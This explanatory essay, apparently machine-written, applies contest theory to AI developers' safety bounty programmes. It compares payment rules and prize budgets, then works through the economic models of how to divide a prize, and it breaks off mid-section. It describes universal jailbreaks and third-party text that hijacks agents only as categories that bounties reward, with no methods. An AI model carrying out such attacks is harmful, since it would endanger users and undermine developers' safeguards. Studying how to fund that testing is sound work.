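# Contest theory and AI safety bounties: how competing developers should divide rewards for finding flaws

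## Contests, bounties and the rewards AI developers offer

A safety bounty is money that an AI developer promises to outsiders who find flaws in its models' safeguards or behaviour. The idea comes from computer security, where companies have long paid independent researchers to report holes in their software before criminals exploit them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer safety bounties. The flaw might be a way to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, or a weakness that lets a stranger take control of an agent (a model that carries out tasks for a user, for instance in a web browser).

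Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies how people compete for prizes by spending effort they cannot get back. Much of it concerns how an organiser should divide a fixed sum into prizes. The results seem applicable to safety bounties, since several developers offer rewards at the same time to people with the same uncommon skills, and most of those who try win nothing. How closely bounties resemble contests depends on the payment rules, which vary from one bounty to another.

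### All-pay and rank-order

A contest is a competition in which people spend effort to win prizes and do not get the effort back if they lose. The *organiser*, here usually an AI developer, sets the rules and pays the prizes. An *entrant* is a person or team that takes part.

Economists call a contest *all-pay* when every entrant spends effort, whether or not they win. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a contest to test a prototype of a new safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one is a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions, in this case ten. Anthropic offered a reward of up to $15,000, but the programmer Simon Willison reported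 that no participant found a universal jailbreak. If exactly one participant had won the full reward, it would have come to at most $5 for each hour the group spent.

An organiser who uses *rank-order* prizes fixes in advance what first place, second place and so on will earn, whatever the margin between the entrants. What counts is position relative to other people. Anthropic ran a race of this kind in February 2025 with HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. The terms appear in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*: $10,000 for the first participant to pass all eight levels of a challenge, and $20,000 for the first to pass them all with one universal jailbreak. On those terms, somebody who passed the last level an hour after the winner had no claim to anything. (In the event Anthropic was more generous. It paid $55,000 to four teams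 out of 339 participants, which is $25,000 more than the two announced prizes add up to.)

A contest can rank entrants against each other without being all-pay, and it can be all-pay without ranking them. People often conflate the two properties because the standard models of contests have both. In an ordinary auction, bidders compete by rank, but only the winner pays. Anthropic's two-month test was all-pay, but an entrant's reward depended on ten answers from a model, not on beating the other 182 entrants. Neither property applies to a tester on an hourly wage.

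Let V be the reward, p an entrant's chance of winning it and c the cost of the effort. An all-pay entrant bears that cost win or lose, and so expects to gain pV − c. A bidder in an ordinary auction pays only on winning, and so expects to gain p(V − c). With a reward of $25,000, a one-in-five chance of winning and a cost of $4,000, the all-pay entrant expects to gain $1,000 and the bidder $4,200.

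Rank order enters through p. If everyone who reaches a fixed standard collects the reward, p stays at one in five however many others take part. Suppose instead that only the first to reach it collects, and that n equally able entrants each succeed with probability q, independently of one another and in random order. Then any one of them wins with probability

(1 − (1 − q)^n) / n.

With q = 0.2, this gives 0.18 for two entrants, 0.163 for three and 0.148 for four. With three entrants, each can expect to gain about $67, but with four, each would expect to lose about $310. So the same $25,000 supports any number of entrants under one rule and at most three under the other, although the work is all-pay in both cases.

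### Five ways to pay a finder

A *bounty* is a reward promised for any report that meets stated conditions, and the organiser usually pays only the first person to report a given flaw. The rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 for its security bounty are typical. When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays for the first report it received, provided it can fully reproduce the flaw. Later valid reports are *duplicates* and earn nothing. Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one bounty. A report can also be closed as a duplicate because the organiser already knows about the flaw, even if nobody else has reported it. Anthropic warned that it would probably do this with reports about one weakness in Claude Code, its programming tool, because its own engineers were already working on a broader repair.

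A threshold award instead pays for reaching a standard that the organiser sets beforehand. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 on this basis. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defines a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

Unlike bounties and contest prizes, grants pay researchers before they do the work. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes a Cybersecurity Grant Program that had funded 28 research projects in two years from more than a thousand applications.

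| Payment rule | What earns the money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-order prizes | Finishing ahead of other entrants | $20,000 for the first participant in the February 2025 race to pass all eight levels with one universal jailbreak (HackerOne) |
| First valid report | Reporting a given flaw before anyone else | One payment, to the earliest of several duplicate reports, in the security bounty of Anthropic |
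| Fixed price per finding | Reporting something to which the organiser has attached a price | $100, at the discretion of Anthropic, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation |
| Threshold award | Reaching a preset standard | Up to $15,000 for a method that gets a set number of harmful questions answered (Anthropic) |
| Grant paid in advance | Convincing the organiser with a proposal | 28 projects in the grant programme of OpenAI |

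Real programmes mix these rules. A price list nearly always comes with the first-report rule, so the price is fixed but the chance of collecting it depends on whether someone else reports the flaw first. Anthropic's 2024 threshold award still made entrants rivals because it was for *novel* universal jailbreaks, so a second entrant with the same method would meet the standard but fail the novelty condition. Grant applicants also compete. OpenAI's programme funded fewer than 3% of applicants, and nobody paid the others for the time they spent writing proposals. Once a grant is awarded, though, the developer bears the risk that the research finds nothing, whereas the researcher bears it under the other four rules.

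### What the safety programmes reward

In 2023 OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its new bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The objection has some force. A software bounty pays for a specific fault, such as a faulty piece of code, which engineers then remove. A model that gives dangerous answers when someone asks in the right way may contain no such piece. Threshold awards avoid this problem by defining the finding by its result. The organiser pays if the model answers the listed questions, even if nobody yet knows why it does.

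Anthropic took that route in August 2024. Its announcement mentioned an existing invitation-only programme that already rewarded reports of safety issues in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. The new programme differed by targeting safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released and jailbreaks that worked across a range of dangerous topics.

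Anthropic has since raised its maximum reward. It was $25,000 in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited experienced testers to attack filters designed to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That round ended on 18 May, and its participants then moved to a new programme testing a newer model. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from the first half of 2026, gives the current maximum as $35,000, for methods that get a Claude model to answer a predetermined set of harmful biological questions. Entrants must be invited or have an application accepted, and they must have relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

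A larger reward does not by itself make an offer more attractive, because the chance of collecting it may have fallen. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The safeguards had gone through both internal testing and an external bounty programme. An entrant cares about the expected reward, pV, and although the reward V had risen, the chance p of winning it may well have fallen.

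OpenAI runs a close counterpart, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. On 9 July 2026 it turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into this standing private programme, which covers GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* explains that the earlier round required a single method that cleared five biosafety questions. The programme still centres on a predefined biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI can give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion, so an entrant who expects to clear only some of the questions has no announced figure on which to base a decision.

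OpenAI (2026) opened its other safety programme, the public Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March. It is mostly about agents. It rewards reports of text planted by a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. It also covers agents that take prohibited actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about the models' reasoning, and ways round the controls that keep out automated or banned accounts. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people interested in them to its private campaigns. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, gives the top payment as $7,500, though the programme had rewarded only six reports by the time of the forum essay.

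A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that this is far too demanding, since an attack can do substantial damage even if it works only once. The objection seems right about the harm, because someone who sends the same trap to a thousand users can do damage even if it works on far fewer than five hundred. But the condition also helps the organiser's staff, who must check each report, and honest entrants, who know before submitting whether their report will count. A lower threshold would reward more of the dangerous cases but lead to more arguments about whether an attack worked by chance.

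Google has gone furthest in treating AI flaws like software flaws. In 2025 it moved AI flaws from a broader programme for abuse of its products into a reward programme of their own. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the change made the scope and reward amounts clearer. Rewards depend on the type of flaw and the importance of the product. Base awards reach $20,000 for "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets a flagship product to act against its user, and multipliers for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Theft of the model itself earns at most $5,000, which fits a programme concerned chiefly with harm to users. Google pays nothing for jailbreaks because it considers a reward programme the wrong format for problems with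 content, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* notes that such complaints go to the ordinary feedback channels.

Few developers beyond these three had paid programmes for safety flaws when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed seven companies in July 2025. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as the extraction of training data. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no programme.

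### A severity scale without a price

Anthropic's newest programme, which covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, grew out of the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, and that the industry lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for review, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

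The draft that Anthropic then published scores a jailbreak on four criteria. *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and *breadth* measures how many offensive tasks it works for. *Ease of weaponisation* reflects how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and *discoverability* how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it.

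Anthropic attached no reward to these levels in either announcement. If it or another developer did, rewards proportional to severity would have to rise several-fold at each level, so most of the money would go to a few exceptional findings. Although the discoverability score makes sense as a measure of danger, using it to set rewards would, other things being equal, give less to entrants who had worked harder. A technique that anyone could stumble on gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work and stays confidential gets zero.

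### Security bounties are a separate market

The largest rewards that AI developers advertise are for the kinds of faults in code and infrastructure that any software company might have. In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum payment in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring one payment to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Few people will receive that much, as the base bounty for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is ordinarily at most $30,000. The bonuses include a multiplier for well-documented reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme that pays larger bonuses at higher tiers. The loyalty scheme is relevant to what follows because it gives researchers who have already worked on OpenAI's products a reason to continue instead of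 switching to a competitor's.

Google's security rewards are larger still. SecurityWeek reports a top payment of $1.5 million for an attack on the security chip in Google's Pixel phones that needs no action from the phone's owner. In 2025 Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers across its programmes, according to TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*, or about $22,900 each on average. According to Expert Insights, Google had paid a little over $430,000 in total for flaws in AI products by the time it launched a dedicated programme that year. This total is about a fortieth of what Google paid across all its programmes in 2025.

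An estimate of $172,000 for OpenAI's safety bounties would be more than three times what it offers for a universal biology jailbreak and about 23 times what it offers for a hijacked agent. Anthropic's security bounty pays more, but it excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate address.

OpenAI and Google draw the line between the two markets differently. OpenAI classes a planted text that hijacks an agent as a safety problem, while Google treats it as a mixture of security and abuse. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and keep "vulnerability" for the narrower security sense. They surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that each set different limits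 on its scope, which sometimes remained unclear even after careful reading of the documentation. They also found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed, which is a more basic obstacle than the size of any reward.

The terms below are those that the developers or the press had published by late 2026. The last row is for comparison.

| Programme | What it rewards | Who may enter | Top sum | Payment rule |
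|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Public | $7,500 (Quinn) | Payment per accepted finding; hijacking must work at least half the time |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on a set biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 (OpenAI) | Threshold award, with discretionary sums for partial success |
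| Anthropic universal-jailbreak programme | Novel universal jailbreaks on a set of biological questions | Invited researchers and accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 (*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*) | Threshold award with a novelty condition |
| Anthropic cyber-jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock help with cyberattacks | Security researchers, through HackerOne | No sum announced (Anthropic) | Review by Anthropic; no link announced between severity and pay |
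| Google AI reward programme | Rogue actions, data theft, model theft and similar flaws; no jailbreaks | Outside researchers | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers (Particle.news) | Price list by type of flaw and product |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (security only) | Vulnerabilities in products and infrastructure | Independent researchers | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec) | Range by severity, with quality and loyalty bonuses |

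### Two questions about dividing the money

Suppose a developer has $100,000 a year to reward people who find universal jailbreaks. It could promise the whole sum for the best finding, offer two awards of $50,000 or four of $25,000, or keep half the money for partial successes of the kind that OpenAI now rewards at its discretion. Contest theory was developed to answer the question of how a single developer should divide its own budget among finders. The answer depends on what the developer wants from entrants, how they differ in skill, and where else they could spend their time.

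The other question is how much each developer offers. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward to $50,000, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for much the same work. Both developers select people with experience in testing models, and Anthropic opened its 2025 round with participants from the year before. This suggests that the two want the same people, but it doesn't show how many work for both. If OpenAI's extra $25,000 brings in researchers who would otherwise have done something unrelated to AI safety, total searching increases. If it draws them away from Anthropic's programme, scrutiny shifts from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's, and the two companies together spend more for roughly the same work.

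The theory of how to divide rewards among finders doesn't settle how much money each developer should offer alone and how much developers should offer jointly. A developer could divide its budget exactly as the theory recommends and still spend most of it moving the same few people from one programme to another. Joint funding is feasible, since several developers have already sponsored a single contest run by the testing company Gray Swan.

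## How a single organiser should divide a prize

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between first and second place in a competition. He proposed a ratio of three to one but never said what the organiser wanted from the competition, so his answer was rather arbitrary. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) considered an organiser who wants as much effort as possible. They proved that the whole sum should go to first place unless each extra unit of effort is harder for entrants than the last.

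### The model and its equilibrium

Each of n entrants has a skill, s, that nobody else knows. Skills are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows. Effort e costs an entrant e/s, so each unit of effort costs someone of skill 0.5 twice as much as someone of skill 1. The entrants choose their efforts at the same time. The organiser then ranks them by effort and pays prizes fixed in advance.

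A strategy is a rule that sets an entrant's effort for each level of skill they might have. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each entrant knows only their own skill and the distribution of skill in the pool, and no entrant can gain by changing only their own strategy.

To find one, suppose that everybody follows the same rule β(s) and that effort under this rule rises with skill. Ranking people by effort then gives the same order as ranking them by skill. An entrant of skill s who exerts β(t), the effort of somebody with skill t, finishes ahead of exactly those rivals whose skill is below t. If P(t) is the prize that an entrant in this position can expect, the expected gain is

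P(t) − β(t)/s.

In equilibrium nobody gains by imitating a person of different skill, so this expression must be largest at t = s. Setting its derivative with respect to t equal to zero at that point gives

β′(s) = s P′(s).

Somebody with no skill exerts no effort, which fixes the starting point. Adding up from there gives the effort rule

β(s) = ∫₀ˢ t P′(t) dt.

With this rule substituted into the expected gain, the derivative is P′(t)(1 − t/s). This is positive when t is below s and negative when t is above s, so t = s is a maximum. The prize structure affects effort only through P′, the rate at which an entrant's expected prize rises as they overtake slightly better rivals.

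### Three entrants and a budget of 1

Suppose three entrants have skills drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the prize budget is 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, an entrant exerting effort β(t) wins if both rivals have skill below t, which happens with probability P(t) = t². So P′(t) = 2t, and the effort rule gives β(s) = (2/3)s³. Expected effort is therefore 1/6 per entrant, or 0.50 in total.

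If the organiser instead pays two prizes of one half each, an entrant wins one unless both rivals are ahead, so the expected prize is half of 1 − (1 − t)², or t − t²/2. Then P′(t) = 1 − t and β(s) = s²/2 − s³/3. Average effort is 1/12 and total effort is 0.25, half the total with a single prize.

The two effort rules cross where s²/2 = s³, at s = 0.5, the median skill. Entrants below the median work harder for two prizes than for one, and entrants above it work less.

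| Skill | Effort with one prize | Effort with two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

An entrant of skill 0.25 has little chance of beating two rivals but a fair chance of beating one, so a second prize encourages them to try harder. An entrant of skill 1 is sure of a prize in either contest, but with two equal prizes they only have to avoid coming last, which takes a quarter of the effort needed to win a single prize. The weak entrants' extra effort cannot make up for this reduction, because effort is so hard for them that even a large proportional increase is small in absolute terms.

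### Why one prize gives the most effort

In *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Yoon (2014) derives a formula for total effort that makes the theorem easy to prove. Total effort is the sum, over each rank k, of the gap between prize k and the next prize down, multiplied by k and by the expected skill of the entrant ranked k + 1. Three skills drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have expected values of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 in descending order. A single prize of 1 therefore gives 1 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, and two prizes of 0.5 give 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, as before.

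For any other split between first and second place, the same formula gives total effort equal to exactly half the first prize, so Galton's three-to-one split would produce 0.375. In this example, adding a second prize to a fixed first prize doesn't change total effort, because the effort it adds among contestants with skill below 0.75 cancels the effort it removes among those above. Each unit spent on a prize for last place reduces total effort by half a unit.

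The general proof collects the terms that belong to each prize. Let μ_k be the expected skill of the kth-best entrant. A unit of money in the kth prize contributes

kμ_(k+1) − (k − 1)μ_k

to total effort. For the first prize this is μ₂. For any later prize it equals μ_(k+1) minus (k − 1) times the gap between μ_k and μ_(k+1). As μ_(k+1) is smaller than μ₂ to begin with, the later prize always contributes less. Nothing in the argument depends on how skill is distributed, so the organiser can be quite ignorant of the pool and still know that one prize is best.

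The loss from splitting depends on how much the entrants' skill varies. A draft of the original paper, Moldovanu and Sela (2000), gives an example with three entrants in which a unit of effort is half as burdensome for the ablest possible entrant as for the weakest. Two equal prizes then reduce total effort by 15%, not 50%. When all entrants have the same known skill, the draft cites a result of Barut and Kovenock that any division gives the same total effort, provided last place gets nothing. A developer that accepts only experienced applicants has probably narrowed the range of skill, and so loses less by splitting the reward.

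### When each extra hour costs more than the last

The theorem covers linear costs, as in the example, and concave costs, where each extra unit of effort is easier than the one before. It can fail with convex costs, where each extra unit is harder. The most able entrants work the most, so extra effort is already hard for them, and a larger first prize gets little more out of them. The same money in a second prize motivates entrants who are working less and find extra effort easier.

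If effort e costs e^p/s, where a higher p means more convex costs, each entrant's effort is the pth root of what it would be under linear costs. In the three-entrant example, a small second prize raises total effort only if p is greater than 3, so quadratic costs are not convex enough. Yoon uses p = 4 to show that several prizes can be best. At that value, the best second prize is about 6% of the budget, and it raises total effort by only about 0.25%.

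The case for a second prize is stronger in Moldovanu and Sela's narrower pool. With quadratic costs, they find that the organiser should divide the budget roughly 0.63 to 0.37, which yields about 4% more effort than a single prize. Because a second prize mainly encourages weak entrants, they also tested whether an organiser could instead offer a single prize and charge an entry fee that keeps those entrants out. In their example, any fee reduced total effort under a single prize, so two prizes remained better.

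People looking for flaws can have convex or concave costs. Someone who tests models in the evenings after a full-time job has convex costs, because the twentieth hour of the week cuts into their sleep. Someone who has to learn how a safeguard behaves before making any useful attempt has concave costs at first, as does someone who builds a tool that makes each further attempt easy. In Anthropic's two-month test, participants spent an average of about 16 hours each, or two a week, so the average participant was probably nowhere near exhaustion. A few may have worked far more, though, and a large first prize matters most to people like them. On these figures, convex costs are a weak reason for a developer to split a reward.

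### When more effort only improves the odds

In the contests described so far, the entrant who works hardest always wins. But someone searching for flaws may spend a month on a hopeless approach while a rival succeeds in an afternoon. In a *Tullock contest*, more effort raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In the simplest version, an entrant's chance of winning equals their share of all the effort spent.

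One justification for this rule fits flaw-finding rather well. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) describes an older model by Fullerton and McAfee in which effort is the number of ideas that an entrant tries. All the ideas come from the same distribution, and the best one wins. If the entrants try 100 ideas in total, someone who tries 30 of them has a 30% chance of winning.

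Suppose three entrants are equally skilled, effort costs 1 per unit and the prize is 1. If both rivals exert x, an entrant exerting e expects to gain e/(e + 2x) − e. This is largest when 2x/(e + 2x)² = 1. All three choose the same effort in equilibrium, so e = x, which gives x = 2/9 and a total of 0.67. To award a second prize, let the organiser repeat the draw among the two who did not win the first. With prizes V₁ and V₂, each entrant's effort becomes

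x = (4V₁ + V₂) / 18.

A dollar in the second prize produces a quarter as much effort as a dollar in the first, and two equal prizes reduce total effort to 0.42. Schweinzer and Segev (2008), in *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests*, prove that a single prize is best for any number of equally able entrants, as long as there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same effort without randomising. This equilibrium may not exist if small differences in effort affect the chance of winning too much, because entrants would compete so hard that each expected to lose money. Adding smaller prizes for lower ranks can then restore the equilibrium by reducing effort.

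The case for one prize assumes that entrants care only about the average amount they win, though not that hard work always wins. Many people would rather have a certain $5,000 than a one-in-five chance of $25,000. Suppose that entrants value a prize at its square root, so that a prize four times as large is only twice as attractive. In the three-entrant Tullock contest, the organiser should then maximise 4√V₁ + √V₂, which means giving 16/17 of the budget to first place and 1/17 to second. Effort rises by 3% compared with a single prize. Even fairly strong risk aversion justifies only a small second prize here, because extra effort raises the chance of coming first much more than the chance of coming second.

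Moldovanu and Sela conjectured that several prizes would be best for sufficiently risk-averse entrants. Fu, Wang and Wu (2021) later showed in *Multi-prize contests with risk-averse players* that incentives in a Tullock contest with several prizes depend on prudence as well as risk aversion. Prudence is the tendency to take more precautions as the future becomes less certain. Liu and Treich compare a winner-takes-all contest with one made up of several competitions. The two produce equal effort when entrants are risk-neutral, but the several competitions produce more when entrants are both risk-averse and prudent.

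A threshold award is a bigger gamble for an independent researcher who gives up two months of paid work to pursue it than for a security firm whose staff enter a dozen programmes a year, because the firm's wins and losses will average out. A developer that wants independent researchers to take part therefore has more reason to pay for partial success than one that deals mainly with firms.

### When luck affects the result

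Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, a working paper published in 1981, treat luck differently. An entrant's output is effort plus a random amount, and the highest output wins. With two equal entrants, each works until

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = the cost of one more unit of effort,

where W₁ and W₂ are the winner's and loser's prizes, and g(0) measures how likely the two are to be almost equally lucky. Extra effort changes the outcome only in a close finish, and close finishes are rare when luck is important.

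Suppose the gap between the prizes is $20,000 and each entrant's luck is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the output of 20 hours' work. Then g(0) is about 0.014 per hour, so another hour is worth $282 to the entrant. If the standard deviation is 80 hours' work, another hour is worth only $71. The organiser can make up for more luck by widening the gap. A larger loser's prize makes people more willing to enter, but it reduces effort if the winner's prize stays the same. Raising both prizes equally increases what entrants expect to earn without changing effort.

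Lazear and Rosen mainly wanted to explain salaries, such as why a company might pay its president three times as much as a vice-president of similar ability. They considered paying by rank because it may be cheaper to see who did better than to measure what each person produced. This reason is weaker for safety bounties, because a developer has to reproduce a flaw anyway and can then judge how serious it is without comparing it with others. Lazear and Rosen also show that when entrants are indifferent to risk, paying for output directly produces the same effort as the best tournament.

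With more than two entrants, the best prize structure depends on how luck is distributed. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that one prize is best when luck is light-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme luck is very rare, as in the normal distribution. When luck is sufficiently heavy-tailed, so that a few entrants are far luckier than the rest, the organiser should pay the same amount to everyone except the person who comes last. The luckiest entrant is then usually so far ahead that the runner-up could not catch up with any feasible extra effort. The lower ranks are closer together, so effort still makes a difference there.

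Suppose, for example, that luck follows a power law, where the chance of it exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1. With three entrants and quadratic effort costs, two equal prizes then produce 25% more effort than one prize, the reverse of the result in the Tullock contest.

Flaw-finding plausibly has a heavy tail, since most testers find nothing and a few find something severe. But entrants can also partly choose how much luck they face. One researcher may look for small faults that are almost sure to turn up, while another spends the whole two months on a single universal jailbreak. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let entrants choose the distribution of their luck as well as their effort. They find that winner-takes-all is again best for a wide variety of costs, including convex ones. This greatly weakens the argument from heavy tails and somewhat weakens the argument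 from convex costs.

### Repeated attempts and minimum standards

All these models have entrants choose an effort once. Someone testing a chatbot makes an attempt, looks at the result and decides whether to make another. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, model this directly. Each attempt costs c and has a random quality, and the entrant with the best accepted result wins. If entrants can make as many attempts as they like, each continues until a result is good enough that only a fraction

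c / (average prize − last prize)

of attempts would match or beat it. The first prize does not appear separately in this formula.

With three entrants, a budget of $30,000 and a cost of $500 per attempt, the average prize is $10,000. If last place gets nothing, each entrant searches until it finds a result in the top 5%, which takes 20 attempts on average, whether first place gets everything or shares it equally with second. If last place gets $3,000 of the budget, entrants stop at a result in the top 7%, and total spending on attempts falls from $30,000 to $21,000. Paying the last entrant is therefore wasteful, and how the rest is split between first and second makes no difference. This result assumes that entrants are equally skilled. If they weren't, a strong searcher would have more reason than a weak one to care about the first prize, as in Moldovanu and Sela's model.

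Under a threshold award, the organiser pays nothing if nobody reaches a set standard, a condition that most of these models leave out. Drugov and colleagues add a standard to Lazear and Rosen's model and find the level that produces the most effort. If luck has a single most likely value, the best standard is the performance of an entrant who makes the equilibrium effort and has that luck. If luck is also symmetric, half of the entrants pass. This level produces the most effort because it puts as many entrants as possible close to the standard, where extra effort matters most.

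Real thresholds for universal jailbreaks are much harder to meet. Nobody passed in Anthropic's two-month test, and only four teams won money in its February 2025 race, which had 339 participants. By this measure, the standards were too high to get the most work out of the entrants. But Drugov and colleagues assume the organiser puts no value on unspent prize money, and note that the best standard would be higher if it did. A developer also wants to learn whether its safeguard can withstand a serious attack, and it would learn less about that from a lower standard that half of the entrants met.

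When luck is heavy-tailed, Drugov and colleagues conclude that the organiser should set a standard that everyone who makes the expected effort will pass, however unlucky, and pay all of them equally. In the power-law example, this produces 46% more effort than a single prize and removes competition between entrants. It is harder to apply to flaw-finding, where an unlucky searcher may have nothing to show. In the model, even an unlucky entrant's effort produces measurable output, but a month of failed attempts to find a flaw looks much the same as a month of idleness unless the developer keeps records of the testing. With such records, a developer could pay for documented work, though this would be closer to a wage than to a bounty.

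### What the developer wants from the search

A developer may want as much searching as possible, the best single finding, or many different findings. To maximise total searching, the choice is mostly between giving the whole prize to the winner and giving the winner nearly all of it, except where results depend on heavy-tailed luck that entrants can't control.

If the developer cares most about the best single finding, the case for one prize seems even stronger. Yoon shows that a single prize also maximises the expected effort of the hardest-working entrant when costs are linear or concave. In the three-entrant example, that effort falls from 0.33 with one prize to 0.13 with two equal prizes, a larger proportional fall than in total effort. The developer should maximise the hardest worker's effort if finding a severe flaw takes a long chain of work by one person. But if every hour of testing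 is an equally good draw from the same pool of ideas, the developer should maximise total effort, because the best finding from 300 hours is just as good whether one person or ten people put them in.

The distinction also affects how many people to invite. With one prize and linear costs, another entrant always raises total effort, but can lower the hardest worker's expected effort if most of the pool is highly skilled. In Yoon's example, where the probability of having skill below s is s⁶, the expected top effort falls steadily from 0.54 with two entrants towards 0.50 as more people enter. A developer looking for one deep finding therefore gains little by adding similarly skilled experts.

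Some developers may care more about who takes part than about how hard entrants work. In *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) find that an organiser who wants to attract as many entrants as possible above some level of skill should divide the budget equally among the top k entrants. The three-entrant example suggests why. An entrant of median skill can expect to gain 0.08 after costs with one prize and 0.21 with two equal prizes. The ablest possible entrant gains 0.33 either way, and everyone else does better with two prizes, but the organiser gets less work. Participation becomes a concern once entrants have other options.

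None of the rank-order models deals with wide coverage. They measure all work on a single scale, so two people who find the same flaw count for as much as two people who find different ones. A single prize for the most severe finding may even lead everyone to search the same area. Suppose three equally able entrants can search three areas, one of which probably contains the worst flaws. With a single prize, all three entrants have reason to search that area. If the developer instead offers a third of the budget for each area, an entrant who searches an area alone can collect the full third, while one who joins a rival can expect only half of it, so the entrants spread out. These equal prizes reward different discoveries rather than different ranks. However, the developer must name the areas beforehand, and the flaws it most needs to hear about may be in areas it has not thought of.

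## How entrants choose among simultaneous contests

A researcher who could enter either of two contests has to choose one before deciding how hard to work. Entrants sort themselves by skill through these choices, a process economists call *self-selection*. A larger prize can therefore change who enters as well as how hard they work.

Deng and colleagues solve this problem for any number of organisers and any rank-order prizes. Each of n entrants sees all the prizes, picks one contest and chooses how much effort to make. Each contest otherwise works as in Moldovanu and Sela's model, where effort e costs e/s for an entrant of skill s.

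### The expected-prize curve

What a contest is worth to an entrant depends on how many of the other n − 1 people enter it and finish ahead. Let φ be the probability that any one of them does both. If their skills are independent, the number ahead follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. An entrant wins the kth prize, w_k, when exactly k − 1 people are ahead, so the expected prize is

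x(φ) = Σ w_k × C(n − 1, k − 1) × φ^(k−1) × (1 − φ)^(n−k).

The sum runs over every rank k from 1 to n, and C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from n − 1. This function is the *expected-prize curve*, or the interim allocation function in the technical papers. It equals the first prize at φ = 0, when nobody is ahead, and falls as φ rises unless all n prizes are equal. In a winner-takes-all contest with prize V, only the first term remains, so the curve is V(1 − φ)^(n−1).

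The table gives three curves for a pool of 11 people.

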